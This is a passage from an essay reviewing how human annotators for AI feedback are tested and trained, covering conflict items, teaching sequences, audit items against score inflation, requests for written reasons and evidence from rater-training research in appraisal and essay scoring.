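Luck can affect who passes any short test. Hazra and colleagues gave crowd workers a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. Each item asked them to confirm or reject a risk category, so a guesser had an even chance on each item and about a 5% chance of passing. Guessing therefore can't explain why 24 of the 33 workers passed. But someone who was right 70% of the time would have had a 38% chance of passing, so a few of the 24 may well have been weaker than their scores suggested.

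There is little evidence from settings closer to AI feedback. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) gave 20 people short visual and auditory tests before a long session of rating how engaging gameplay videos were. The tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would be a reliable annotator. That is encouraging, but it means 16 correct predictions out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%.

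Calibration tests may not predict later accuracy as well in AI feedback as they do in essay scoring. Palermo found that raters were less accurate on writing answers, which they scored with a general rubric, than on research answers, which had a rubric for each question. Palermo thinks one reason is probably that the general rubric gave raters less direct guidance. Guidelines for AI feedback are usually general too. Annotators in the Tencent study applied the same four criteria to reports on thousands of questions. Their later accuracy is therefore likely to be harder to predict than that of raters who score answers against a fixed list of required content.

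Essay raters also try to match a score that experts have agreed on, whereas some questions in AI feedback have no stable answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the least consistent annotators from a dataset reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear what later accuracy would mean on such items. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how OpenAI's researchers selected annotators for InstructGPT by how often they agreed with the researchers themselves. A high score could at best predict that an annotator would keep agreeing with the researchers.

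Finally, Palermo's raters worked in 2017, before anyone could pass a test with ChatGPT's help and then work without it. For these reasons, I expect calibration tests in AI feedback to predict later accuracy no better than those in essay scoring, and quite possibly worse.

### The same reference answers before and after

Ricker-Pedley and Palermo both measured later accuracy as agreement with expert scores, the same measure used to qualify the raters. This is sensible if the experts applied the criteria correctly. But if the experts and raters share a shortcut, the shortcut will raise the raters' scores on both the test and the later work, and the test will appear to predict accuracy.

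Suppose the people who write the reference answers in the running example always choose the longer response. An annotator who does the same will match them on every item, both in the test and afterwards. A careful annotator will match them on only 64% of pairs. The test will predict later agreement with the reference answers extremely well, but it will wrongly rank the annotator who chooses by length above the careful one.

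A calibration test can mispredict later accuracy even when all its reference answers are correct. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 90% of the gold items, both those in the test and those hidden in the work. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will score about 90% on both sets, and a careful annotator 85%. But on ordinary pairs, where the longer answer is correct only 70% of the time, the careful annotator is far more accurate.

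Palermo's results show that expert scores can expose some surface effects. Raters made more errors on answers with sophisticated vocabulary or varied sentences, so these features evidently didn't affect the experts in quite the same way. If a feature had influenced both groups equally, its effect would not have shown up as rater error. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* warns that calibration itself can create hidden errors of this kind by giving raters a shared but incorrect understanding of a rubric, especially when the reference scores come from a consensus among raters.

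To find out whether a test predicts correct judgement, researchers would need a measure of later work that doesn't depend on the same people's opinions. For example, they could fact-check a random sample of the answers that annotators preferred, paying particular attention to conflict items, and see whether the annotators with the best test scores had chosen more accurate answers.

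## How can a test separate the criteria from a shortcut?

A test item can show whether an annotator is applying the criteria or using a shortcut only if the two lead to different answers. Nearly all of the test's evidence therefore comes from these conflict items.

### Two tests of 20 items

Suppose the organiser in the running example sets a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 14. If the items are a random sample of ordinary work, an annotator who always picks the longer answer passes whenever six or fewer are conflict items, which happens 61% of the time. If the organiser instead includes ten conflict items, this annotator scores ten and fails. A careful annotator, who is right 85% of the time on either kind of item, passes both tests 98% of the time.

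Few annotators follow a shortcut all the time. The table adds one who, on a random half of the items, picks the longer answer without reading, and who judges the rest carefully. It also adds a stricter rule that requires at least seven correct answers on the ten conflict items and at least seven on the other ten.

| Chance of passing | 20 ordinary items, 14 right | Ten conflict items and ten others, 14 right | Ten conflict items and ten others, seven right of each |
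|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks the longer answer half the time, otherwise careful | 86% | 50% | 8% |
| Careful | 98% | 98% | 90% |

An annotator who uses the shortcut only some of the time is the hardest to catch. Adding conflict items cuts this annotator's chance of passing from 86% to 50%, and scoring those items separately cuts it to 8%. Separate scoring works better because good marks on the easy half of the test can no longer make up for bad marks on the conflict items. However, it also causes one careful annotator in ten to fail.

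A test made up only of conflict items, where the better answer is the shorter one, would be a mistake, because someone who always picked the shorter answer would get full marks. If the test has ten conflict items and ten items where the better answer is longer, always picking the shorter answer scores ten out of 20, and so does always picking the longer one.

With conflict items added, the total score also no longer estimates accuracy at work, where only 30% of pairs are of this kind. The organiser can correct for this by weighting the score on conflict items by 0.3 and the score on the other items by 0.7. For the annotator who always picks the longer answer, this gives 0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 100%, or 70%, which matches their accuracy at work.

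### The fewest items that single out one rule

Length is only one of many possible shortcuts, so an organiser needs to know how many items it takes to exclude them all. Computer scientists have studied much the same problem from the teacher's side. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a teacher who wants a pupil to identify one rule from a known list of candidates. The teacher shows examples with their correct answers. A teaching sequence for a rule is a set of examples that fits that rule and no other on the list. The teaching dimension of the list *C* is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the most examples:

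TD(*C*) = max over rules *c* in *C* of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*)

In a test, the organiser shows the same items without the answers and works out the annotator's rule from the answers the annotator gives. An annotator who gets them all right must be following the criteria, provided that the annotator's rule is on the list and the annotator makes no slips. The organiser needs a teaching sequence only for the criteria, so the test never needs more items than the teaching dimension.

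To build such a test, the organiser lists the wrong rules, notes which ones each available item would expose, and looks for the fewest items that together expose them all. Goldman and Kearns prove that this is the same as the minimum set cover problem. Finding the smallest set can take an impractical amount of computing, but the simple method of repeatedly adding the item that exposes the most remaining wrong rules comes reasonably close.

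Suppose, for example, that an answer should pass if it is accurate, relevant and complete, and that length and formatting don't matter. Five yes-or-no features can occur in 32 combinations, but five items are enough:

| Item | Accurate | Relevant | Complete | Long | Formatted | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
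| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fail |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Fail |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Fail |

Items 1 and 2 show that an answer can pass whether or not it is long and formatted. Items 3 to 5 each differ from item 1 in one feature, which shows that the feature is necessary. Rules of this type require some features to be present or absent and ignore the rest. Goldman and Kearns prove that when *r* features matter, *r* + 2 examples are enough for such a rule, and that fewer are enough only if every feature matters.

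The proof assumes that annotators never make mistakes. A careful annotator who is right 85% of the time on each item has only a 44% chance of getting all five right, and someone who ignores completeness altogether gets four out of five. The organiser therefore needs several items of each kind and a separate score for each kind. Even then, with ten items of each kind and a pass mark of seven on each of the five kinds, 23% of careful annotators would fail.

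Some lists of rules are much harder to separate. In the worst case, each item exposes only one wrong rule, so the test needs as many items as there are wrong rules. Guidelines with many separate clauses can come close to this. Hazra and colleagues defined 48 sub-risks, and if each of 48 annotators had misread a different one, a test might need 48 items to catch them all. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that for some rules built by joining features with "and" and "or", the number of examples needed grows exponentially. A guideline full of exceptions may therefore have no complete test short enough to be practical.

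### Keystone sets

People generally trust school and university exams, even though they are short. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the consistent way people misunderstand things. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

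They define a keystone set formally. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F* the set of all interpretations people might have, including wrong ones. A set of questions is a keystone set if anyone whose interpretation is in *F* and who answers every question correctly must have the interpretation *f*\*, and if removing any question would break this guarantee. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, it is a teaching sequence for the correct rule, with people's likely misunderstandings as the other candidate rules.

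Gold items can therefore rule out only the misunderstandings that their designer has thought of. If the designer knows that annotators favour length and formatting but not that they favour a confident tone, someone who judges by tone may pass. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that human misunderstandings are few and predictable, but they don't measure this. The assumption is plausible for haiku but less safe for a guideline for judging which of two research reports is more useful.

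A chatbot can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified roughly 27% of examples and failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. These models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current ones would presumably do much better. Even so, questions chosen to catch human misunderstandings may not catch a machine's, so a test that works for unaided annotators may work poorly for those who secretly consult a chatbot.

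Organisers can look for likely shortcuts by checking how often simple features such as length predict the reference answers, studying the mistakes in a pilot round, and seeing whether people who haven't read the guidelines can pass.

Test designers can also mix in some pairs drawn at random from ordinary work, which will tend to catch unknown shortcuts that are often wrong. A shortcut that gives the wrong answer on 30% of pairs has less than a 0.1% chance of getting every one of 20 random pairs right. One that is wrong on 5% has a 36% chance, but it also does less harm.

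### New items and practised ones

An organiser who suspects that annotators remember the answers can compare their scores on practised items with their scores on new ones. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless studied a similar problem with GRE mathematics questions in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (2004). They gave groups of undergraduates, 406 students in all, different first tests and then the same second test. Each group's first test included close variants of a different set of questions from the second. Their later summary, *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Questions GRE* (2014), reports that students seemed to benefit from having seen a question with the same mathematical structure.

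A question can therefore be new in style, in content, or in both. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) explain that questions that shared both style and mathematical content with an earlier one were generally easier than those that shared only the content. Questions that looked like an earlier one but needed different mathematics were the hardest. Koretz and Béguin suggest that the familiar appearance may have distracted students from the content, though they don't consider this settled.

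For annotators, the equivalent is an item that looks like one from training but has a different correct answer. Suppose a training example showed that a reply with three sources should beat one with none. A test item that only changes the topic reveals less than one that keeps the three sources but makes them irrelevant to the question. An annotator who has learned only what the training example looked like will get the second item wrong.

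Small differences between scores on new and practised items mean little. If an annotator with a steady accuracy of 85% answers 20 items of each kind, the two scores will differ by three or more items about 26% of the time by chance. Chance would rarely produce a difference of six or more, so long as the two sets are equally difficult.

This comparison detects memorised answers, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer will show no drop on new items. New items also don't stay new for long if annotators share them, so organisers must keep writing more.

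### Pairs that differ in one feature

Organisers can test for many surface shortcuts at once by making two versions of an item. For example, the first version might have a long, confident answer that gets a date right and a short, cautious one that gets it wrong. The second version swaps the dates and changes nothing else. Anyone who judges only by length, tone, formatting or any combination of them will make the same choice both times and be right exactly once, so the organisers don't need to know which of these features an annotator relies on.

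The organiser can then count only the pairs on which an annotator gets both versions right. With ten pairs and a pass mark of five, a careful annotator passes 97% of the time, a guesser passes 8% of the time, and someone who follows a fixed surface rule never passes.

A complementary design changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the verdict stays the same. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they gave lawyers a longer version of the weaker document. The main difficulty with such pairs is that extra length can bring extra substance. An editor can change a date without touching anything else, but can hardly double the length of a legal memo without changing its content.

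Annotators can game these pairs if they notice them, because they can compare two almost identical items side by side and see which fact the organiser changed. The organiser can show the items days or weeks apart, but the annotator may have changed by then. Errors introduced by editing can also form a pattern. If the wrong answer always contains a wrong date, annotators will learn to check the dates and ignore the argument.

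### Audit items and score inflation

Schools have more experience than AI companies with people preparing for the same kind of test year after year. One result is score inflation, in which scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does. According to Koretz and Béguin, this happens mainly because tests keep repeating the same features, so teachers and pupils learn those features instead of the subject.

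A preparation book for a test that Massachusetts gives to 15- and 16-year-olds advises pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers. A pupil who sees a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 can then write 10 for the longest side without knowing the theorem. If the short sides are 4 and 5, the longest is √41, which the pupil can't work out from those ratios.

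Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways in which preparation can inflate scores. Teachers may spend more time on topics that the test covers and less on those it leaves out, so pupils really improve at the tested topics but the score overstates their knowledge of the whole subject. They may also coach pupils in unimportant details of the questions, such as the whole-number answers. Koretz and Béguin describe how much a feature affects the score by its test weight:

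λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

Here ζ is the test score and πᵢ is a person's performance on feature *i*, so λᵢ is how much the score rises as that performance improves. The inference weight is how much the feature matters to what the organiser wants to know. In the running example, recognising the longer answer has a large test weight and an inference weight of zero.

One proposal is to put audit items in the test itself. These items avoid the usual repetitions by covering relevant content that the test normally leaves out or by presenting the usual content in an unusual way. A separate audit test would be less reliable, because people may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result.

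The organiser compares changes in scores over time as well as the scores themselves. Suppose annotators' average on the usual gold items rises from 80% to 92% in six months, while their average on audit items rises from 75% to 77%. The initial five-point gap may only mean that the audit items are harder. But 10 of the 12 points gained on the usual items don't carry over to the audit items, so they are probably inflation.

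The evidence that this works in practice is encouraging but limited. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three school grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit items often performed as expected, even though the studies had severe biases that made inflation harder to detect. No comparable trial with AI annotators seems to exist.

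It is difficult to decide when to introduce audit items. If organisers include them from the start, they have a baseline for later comparison, but they don't yet know which shortcuts people will find. If they wait, they can look at preparation books or annotators' online forums and write items that target the tricks people use. But by then practice has made the usual items easier, so nobody knows how the usual and new items would have compared in difficulty without it.

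Koretz and Béguin discuss getting round this by giving both kinds of item to people who have not prepared for the test. An AI company could use new recruits, but they would need a reason to try. In one school trial that Koretz and Béguin knew of, most students skipped the difficult questions that required a written answer.

Goodhart's law applies to audit items too, because annotators will prepare for them once they recognise them. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest rotating several sets and keeping any one pattern rare, so that learning it isn't worth the effort. An audit item hidden among ordinary work will also stand out if it looks deliberately odd, so the best ones are probably unusual cases that arise in ordinary work.

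### Written reasons and marked evidence

All the designs above infer how annotators judge from the answers they choose. An organiser can also ask annotators for their evidence. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. Some workers gave only a verdict. Others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. In a third version, reviewers saw one worker's verdict and excerpt and said whether they agreed.

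The researchers collected five verdicts on each of 700 pages for every version and compared them with expert judgements. These are the results when they counted each page simply as relevant or not:

| Method | Accuracy with one worker | Accuracy with five workers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% | 86% |
| Verdict and excerpt, ignoring the excerpts | 80% | 92% |
| Verdict and excerpt, discarding workers whose excerpts overlapped little with others' | Not applicable | 96% |
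| One worker, then review | 85% (one reviewer) | 96% (four reviewers) |

Asking for an excerpt improved a single worker's accuracy by 15 percentage points, although nobody looked at the excerpts. Newcomers took longer, but the excerpt added little time for workers who did at least 20 tasks, who eventually took about 29 seconds with it and 27 without. These workers were only 8% of the total but produced about half the judgements.

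McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to find an excerpt encourages reflection and makes cheating less attractive, since inventing a plausible excerpt for a random verdict might take as much effort as doing the job. They tested this only indirectly, through the accuracy of the verdicts. The gain doesn't prove that people began to think harder, because careless workers may have avoided the more demanding version. An organiser benefits either way, but excerpts improve an annotator's judgement only if they encourage reflection.

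The excerpts also helped reviewers catch mistakes. The first workers were wrong on 22% of the pages, and the reviewers corrected 82% of those errors without adding any of their own. One worker marked a page as definitely not relevant but copied a passage offering dogs in need of a new home. The reviewer concluded that the worker had clicked the wrong button. Without the excerpt, the verdict would have looked like a failure to understand the task.

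To filter the results, McDonnell and colleagues compared every pair of excerpts for a page and kept the workers whose excerpts closely matched at least one other person's. This raised accuracy from 92% to 96%, so workers who chose similar evidence tended to be right. But workers can also choose the same excerpt because they share a shortcut. If they all search the page for the word "dog", they will copy the same sentence whether or not the page helps anyone adopt a dog.

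Annotators can game a request for evidence by choosing first and then looking for a sentence that fits. This study also let them type a fixed phrase if no text on the page supported their verdict, which is easier than finding a sentence. They did so in about 10% of cases. Pages that are mostly pictures make this option necessary, but an organiser should check who uses it often.

### Reasons written after the fact

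People can also sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people don't notice that someone has swapped their choice and then defend the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers. In 200 cases the researchers swapped the choice before asking for a justification. Some participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred the answer they had rejected.

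Other participants didn't report the swap either, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about their real reasons. A third group wrote only vague praise that would have suited either answer.

The participants may not have had strong preferences. They agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. People can more easily talk themselves into the other answer when the two seem about equally good. An annotator who has found a clear factual error might be much harder to fool. Even so, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how someone made a choice, particularly in close cases.

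AI makes the problem worse because an annotator can choose the longer answer, paste both into a chatbot and ask why that one is better. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested were good at stating rules they couldn't reliably apply, so a polished explanation may not show that either the annotator or the chatbot understood the criteria. Copied excerpts are no safer, because a chatbot can find a suitable sentence in seconds. Faking an excerpt still took some work in 2016, when McDonnell and colleagues published their results.

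An organiser can make reasons harder to fake by testing whether an annotator's verdict depends on them. If an annotator prefers an answer "because it gives the correct dose", a later item can contain a similar answer with the wrong dose. An annotator who relied on the dose should reject it. A supervisor can also ask follow-up questions live, though this takes far more time than marking a test and favours people who talk well.

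### Naming the criterion that decided the case

It takes less work to ask annotators which criterion decided their choice. The guidelines in the Tencent study, for instance, rank four criteria. A test could give credit only to annotators who both choose the right report and name the right criterion.

Requiring annotators to name the right criterion as well as choose the right report makes lucky passes much rarer. A guesser has a 50% chance of choosing the right report, but with four criteria to pick from, only a 12.5% chance of getting both right. On a ten-item test with a pass mark of seven, the chance of passing by guesswork falls from 17% to about one in 25,000.

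Good annotators will lose marks too, however, so the pass mark has to change with the format of the question. Suppose a careful annotator chooses correctly 85% of the time and, after a correct choice, names the expected criterion 80% of the time. They would get full credit on 68% of items and pass only 60% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to five raises their chance of passing to 94%, while a guesser's is still only 0.4%.

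It must also be clear which criterion the annotator is expected to name. A report that leaves out half the topic may be both less useful and less complete, so two people who understand the guidelines perfectly could give different reasons for rejecting it. Such items are better for discussion than for a test. The best test items put two criteria in conflict, for example by pairing a complete and elegant report on the wrong question with a rough one on the right question. They also show whether an annotator knows which criterion has priority.

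There seems to be no study of how well this method identifies annotators who understand their criteria, and those who don't could get round it. Someone who always picks the longer report can say that it was more complete, and will often be right. The organiser can include long reports that repeat themselves and short ones that cover everything, so that this explanation is sometimes wrong. Without such items, annotators could pass by learning which criterion to name for each shortcut.

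## Does training teach the criteria or only the expected answers?

Good training brings people's scores closer to the experts', even on cases they haven't seen. It is harder to tell whether they have learned the criteria or only the experts' habits, because both usually lead to the same score. Most of the evidence comes from job appraisal, in which managers rate employees, and from essay scoring. Researchers in these fields have compared training methods since the 1970s, and AI feedback projects now use many of the same methods.

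### Four kinds of rater training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted the methods into four kinds. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) explain what each involves in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*

Rater error training warns people about common biases, such as leniency (scoring everyone too high), central tendency (avoiding both ends of the scale) and the halo effect (letting one striking quality influence every score). The trainer defines these biases, shows how they distort a set of scores, and may ask trainees to discuss how to avoid them when rating fictitious employees in a video.

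Performance dimension training teaches raters the separate qualities they must score. They learn what each one means and sometimes help design or revise the scale. For an AI annotator, this would include learning that an answer can be complete but inaccurate, or accurate but incomplete.

Behavioural observation training focuses on noticing and remembering what happened. Trainees practise taking notes or keeping a diary, and the trainer may test them by asking which events on a list occurred.

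Frame-of-reference training tries to give all raters the same standard. The trainer explains the qualities to be scored and shows examples of good, middling and poor work, with the experts' scores. Trainees score practice examples and justify their scores. The trainer then reveals the correct scores, and the group discusses where and why theirs differed. Hazra and colleagues prepared the annotators for their tutoring benchmark in much this way, with clear and borderline examples, a practice round and a discussion of disagreements.

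Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026), who train people to assess teaching in healthcare, match these methods to the steps of a judgement in *Teaching raters to see*:

| Step | What the rater has to do | Training that develops it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Notice the behaviour that matters | Performance dimension training |
| Process | Separate what happened from impressions of it, and relate it to the criteria | Behavioural observation and frame-of-reference training |
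| Rate | Turn that interpretation into a score | Frame-of-reference training |

Setnik and colleagues based this scheme on the literature and didn't test it experimentally, but it helps explain why handing out guidelines isn't enough. As they put it, "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". An annotator may know that accuracy comes first and still not notice that an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist. Another may notice only that the answer "feels careless", an impression that could just as easily come from its informal tone.

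Setnik and colleagues recommend teaching these skills in stages. Trainees first rate short, simple fragments and immediately see how an expert rated them. They then rate realistic recordings in which the behaviours overlap. Finally, they rate difficult cases alone before discussing them with an expert. In a small pilot, this approach reduced the time experts spent on training and produced reliability that the researchers call promising.

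### Warnings can make raters less accurate

Rater error training, which is meant to stop raters from taking shortcuts, can make their scores less accurate. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) reviews the early experiments. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training, and had them rate two instructors. Students given error training gave fewer lenient scores and showed less of a halo effect, but their scores were further from the reference scores than those of untrained students.

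Pulakos found a similar pattern in 1984 with 108 undergraduates who rated videos of managers talking to employees. Training lasted 75 minutes. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate scores, and error training produced the least accurate, again worse than no training.

This is probably because error training teaches people what a set of scores should look like. If most employees are good, most scores should be high, but a rater who fears being lenient will mark some good employees down. A rater who fears the halo effect will give different scores to qualities that deserve the same score.

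A warning about length could do the same to annotators. Suppose it makes the careful annotator in the running example suspicious of long answers, so that accuracy rises from 85% to 95% where the shorter answer is better but falls to 75% where the longer one is. The longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, so overall accuracy drops from 85% to 81%. On a test of only conflict items, the annotator would appear to have improved.

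An organiser can instead warn annotators by showing them one long answer that is worse than its rival and another that is better, and explaining both verdicts. In 1975, Latham, Wexley and Pursell trained managers with examples of interviews in which a particular bias would lead to the wrong score. Six months later, these managers made fewer of the errors than an untrained group. However, as Raczynski points out, the test compared average scores between two versions of each interview and didn't compare them with expert scores, so it doesn't establish that the managers had become more accurate.

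### How much does frame-of-reference training help?

Reviews of the experiments agree that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, but disagree on how much. They report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Woehr and Huffcutt found an effect of 0.83, according to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues. With an effect of that size, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones if accuracy follows a normal distribution.

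*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and found a smaller effect, 0.50. With an effect of that size, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. The later estimate is probably the better guide because it rests on much more evidence, though the reviews also differed in how they measured accuracy. In the 1994 review, behavioural observation training did nearly as well (0.77), but researchers have studied it far less.

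An effect of 0.50 is useful, but it doesn't show whether trainees learned the criteria or the experts' habits, because these studies generally treat experts' scores as correct.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared the methods in an experiment with 85 psychology students. Groups of 15 to 19 students were trained in errors, in observation, in dimensions together with a frame of reference, in all four methods, or not at all. The students rated an office worker in a video before the training, just after it and a month later. Students who had studied errors knew more about biases, but those trained in all four methods came closest to the experts' ratings of the worker's main tasks. Students remembered events in a short film better with each attempt, whichever training they had received, probably because they had practised the test.

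The combined training also did better in a second study, with 42 employees. In both experiments, the researchers changed the actors and the order of the working days to make memory less useful, but people rated the same samples of work each time. Someone could have learned the right scores for these samples without becoming a better judge of other workers.

### Remembering examples or finding a rule

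An annotator may judge practice pairs and learn after each one only whether the choice was correct. The annotator might remember the pairs and judge later ones by how much they resemble them, or might look for a rule that explains all the answers. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (McDaniel et al., 2014) calls people who take the first approach exemplar learners and those who take the second rule learners.

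People who learn the criteria and people who learn only the expected answers can do equally well in training, so researchers need new cases to tell them apart. Herzog and Goldwater (2025) describe how McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*. Participants learned to predict one number from another. The correct answers followed a V-shaped line, but the training covered only the part near the bottom of the V. Afterwards, everyone made good predictions for new numbers within the range they had practised. Outside that range, rule learners continued the line upwards, while exemplar learners went on predicting low values like those they had seen.

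*A Special Issue Introduction*, on cognitive psychology in education, gives a simpler example. Learners studied invented words such as "blasimark", an animal, and "spaksvot", a plant. The last letter decided the category, "k" for animals and "t" for plants. They then classified new words such as "blasimart". People who said they had memorised the words tended to call it an animal because it looks like "blasimark".

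An annotator could make the same mistake. Suppose that in several practice items, the chatbot response marked as better tells someone with chest pain to see a doctor. An annotator who remembers those items but doesn't understand the reason, which is that advice should match the danger, may also prefer an answer that sends someone to a doctor for a paper cut.

Finding a rule doesn't guarantee understanding, though. In these experiments, the researchers' rule fitted every example, and few other rules fitted as well. In annotator training, a rule like "choose the longer answer" may fit most of the practice items. If the longer answer is correct in 18 of 20 practice pairs, someone who always chooses it will be marked correct 18 times and have little reason to stop. Including more conflict items in the practice pairs would give an attentive annotator more reason to doubt the rule.

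People seem to favour learning either rules or examples fairly consistently. Herzog and Goldwater gave participants five learning tasks and three tests of working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Participants tended to favour either rules or examples across the learning tasks, and this tendency was unrelated to working memory. In earlier research on university biology and chemistry courses, rule learners and example learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better when they had to apply it to something new.

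Hiring only rule learners on this evidence would be a mistake. Herzog and Goldwater stress that learning approaches are not fixed traits. People can switch when their approach isn't working, and simple instructions can change which one they use.

The order of examples also affects what people learn. In another experiment, people could sort pictures either by colour pattern or by how the parts were arranged. Rule learners discovered the arrangement when successive pictures belonged to the same category 75% of the time, but relied on colour when this happened 25% of the time. Exemplar learners relied on colour in both cases.

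Organisers could try something similar with practice items by showing several answers in a row that fail for the same reason, such as an unsupported claim, but differ in length, tone and subject. Annotators would then have a better chance of noticing what the answers have in common. But chatbot answers are much more complicated than coloured shapes, so organisers should test this before relying on it.

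### Twenty essays and the correct scores

In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) tried a very simple form of training. People with little or no experience scored 20 essays and saw the correct score immediately after each one. This session was also their test. The 14 who passed went on to score other essays, and Attali compared them with 16 raters who had long experience with the task.

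A patent, *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, gives more details of what appears to be the same experiment. The 48 trainees, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, took 32 minutes on average. They could open the scoring guide and examples of each score at any time, but spent very little time on the guide. They received three points for matching the correct score and one for missing it by a single point on the six-point scale.

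The new raters' scores were similar to the experienced raters' in most respects. These are the median correlations between a rater's scores and four other measures:

| Correlated with | Newly trained raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's "true" score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| The true score of another essay by the same person | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| The same person's result on a verbal test | 0.53 | 0.55 |
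| The number of words in the essay | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The first row favours the experienced raters, because the researchers calculated the true scores from those raters' own judgements. The next two rows are more informative. The new raters' scores predicted the essay writers' performance elsewhere almost as well as the experienced raters' scores did, which might not have happened if the new raters had merely learned to imitate the experts' taste in essays.

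The last row is the most surprising. The new raters' scores depended less on length than the experts' did, although hurried beginners would be expected to rely on it more. Random error could explain this, since noisier scores correlate less strongly with everything. If the first row is a fair measure of that noise, the noise would reduce the correlation with length from 0.61 to about 0.53, close to the actual figure. But it should also have reduced the correlations in the second and third rows to about 0.51 and 0.48, and they were higher than that. So the new raters may really have relied less on length, though it is hard to be sure with groups of 14 and 16 people.

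It is also unclear how much the training taught the trainees. Only 14 of the 48 passed, and everyone who failed was excluded from the comparison. If half the variation in their test scores reflected lasting differences in ability, choosing the best 14 would raise average ability by about 0.8 standard deviations, even if nobody had learned anything. To measure the effect of training, the study would have needed a group that scored the same 20 essays without seeing the correct scores.

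Even if the trainees did learn, they practised on a single essay question. An annotator who judges chatbots may see a new question on every item, so remembered examples help less and the criteria matter more.

Davis (2014) found that training experienced teachers to rate improved their agreement with one another and with reference scores. The more proficient raters went back to the example responses more often and took longer to decide. Consulting the examples may have improved their ratings, or more conscientious people may both consult examples more and rate better. In either case, an organiser should keep the examples available during ordinary work and pay enough per item that annotators have time to open them.

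### Training alone or in a group

Group discussion is expensive because everyone has to meet with a trainer at the same time. Raczynski tested whether it was worth the cost in a randomised trial with 66 raters from a school writing test in the US state of Georgia, all of whom had scored at least one earlier project.

Both groups used the same materials. For each of four qualities (ideas, organisation, style, and conventions such as grammar), raters studied 18 essays that covered every score from 1 to 5, with a note explaining each score. They then scored ten practice essays and read the explanation after each. Raters in the self-paced group worked alone and each had two individual meetings with a trainer. The collaborative group discussed the essays with a trainer. Four people dropped out. The remaining 62 scored 50 new essays, and Raczynski counted how often their scores exactly matched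 the experts' scores.

They did so about 71% of the time for ideas and 76% for organisation, with style and conventions in between. The two methods gave almost the same results. For ideas, the difference was about 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly four points. Most self-paced raters finished training in six hours, while the groups took nine.

Raczynski concludes that working alone is as effective as discussion. The trial can't rule out a small difference, particularly since raters trained in only six groups, and one good or bad trainer could have influenced a whole group. But it makes a large benefit from discussion unlikely, at least for experienced raters who already receive written reasons.

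Raczynski expected discussion to help with difficult essays, and tested this by comparing essays on which all four experts had agreed with those on which one had disagreed. For ideas, a self-paced rater matched the agreed score about 79% of the time on undisputed essays but only 63% on disputed ones, and discussion made no clear difference. For organisation, raters who had discussed essays lost more accuracy on the disputed ones than those who had worked alone. That result was only just significant and was one of four such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

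The disputed essays are relevant to AI feedback because it also involves many difficult questions. Only about a quarter to a third of the training essays had divided the experts, and Raczynski suggests studying whether including more of them would help. Essays that split the experts two against two appeared in neither the training nor the test. Annotators who practise only on clear cases may pass easily and then struggle with the cases where a developer most needs a human opinion.

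Because every rater received training, the trial doesn't show how much the training improved accuracy. The raters had matched experts on about 65% of check essays in their previous project, but those essays came from a different test.

### Do reasons help?

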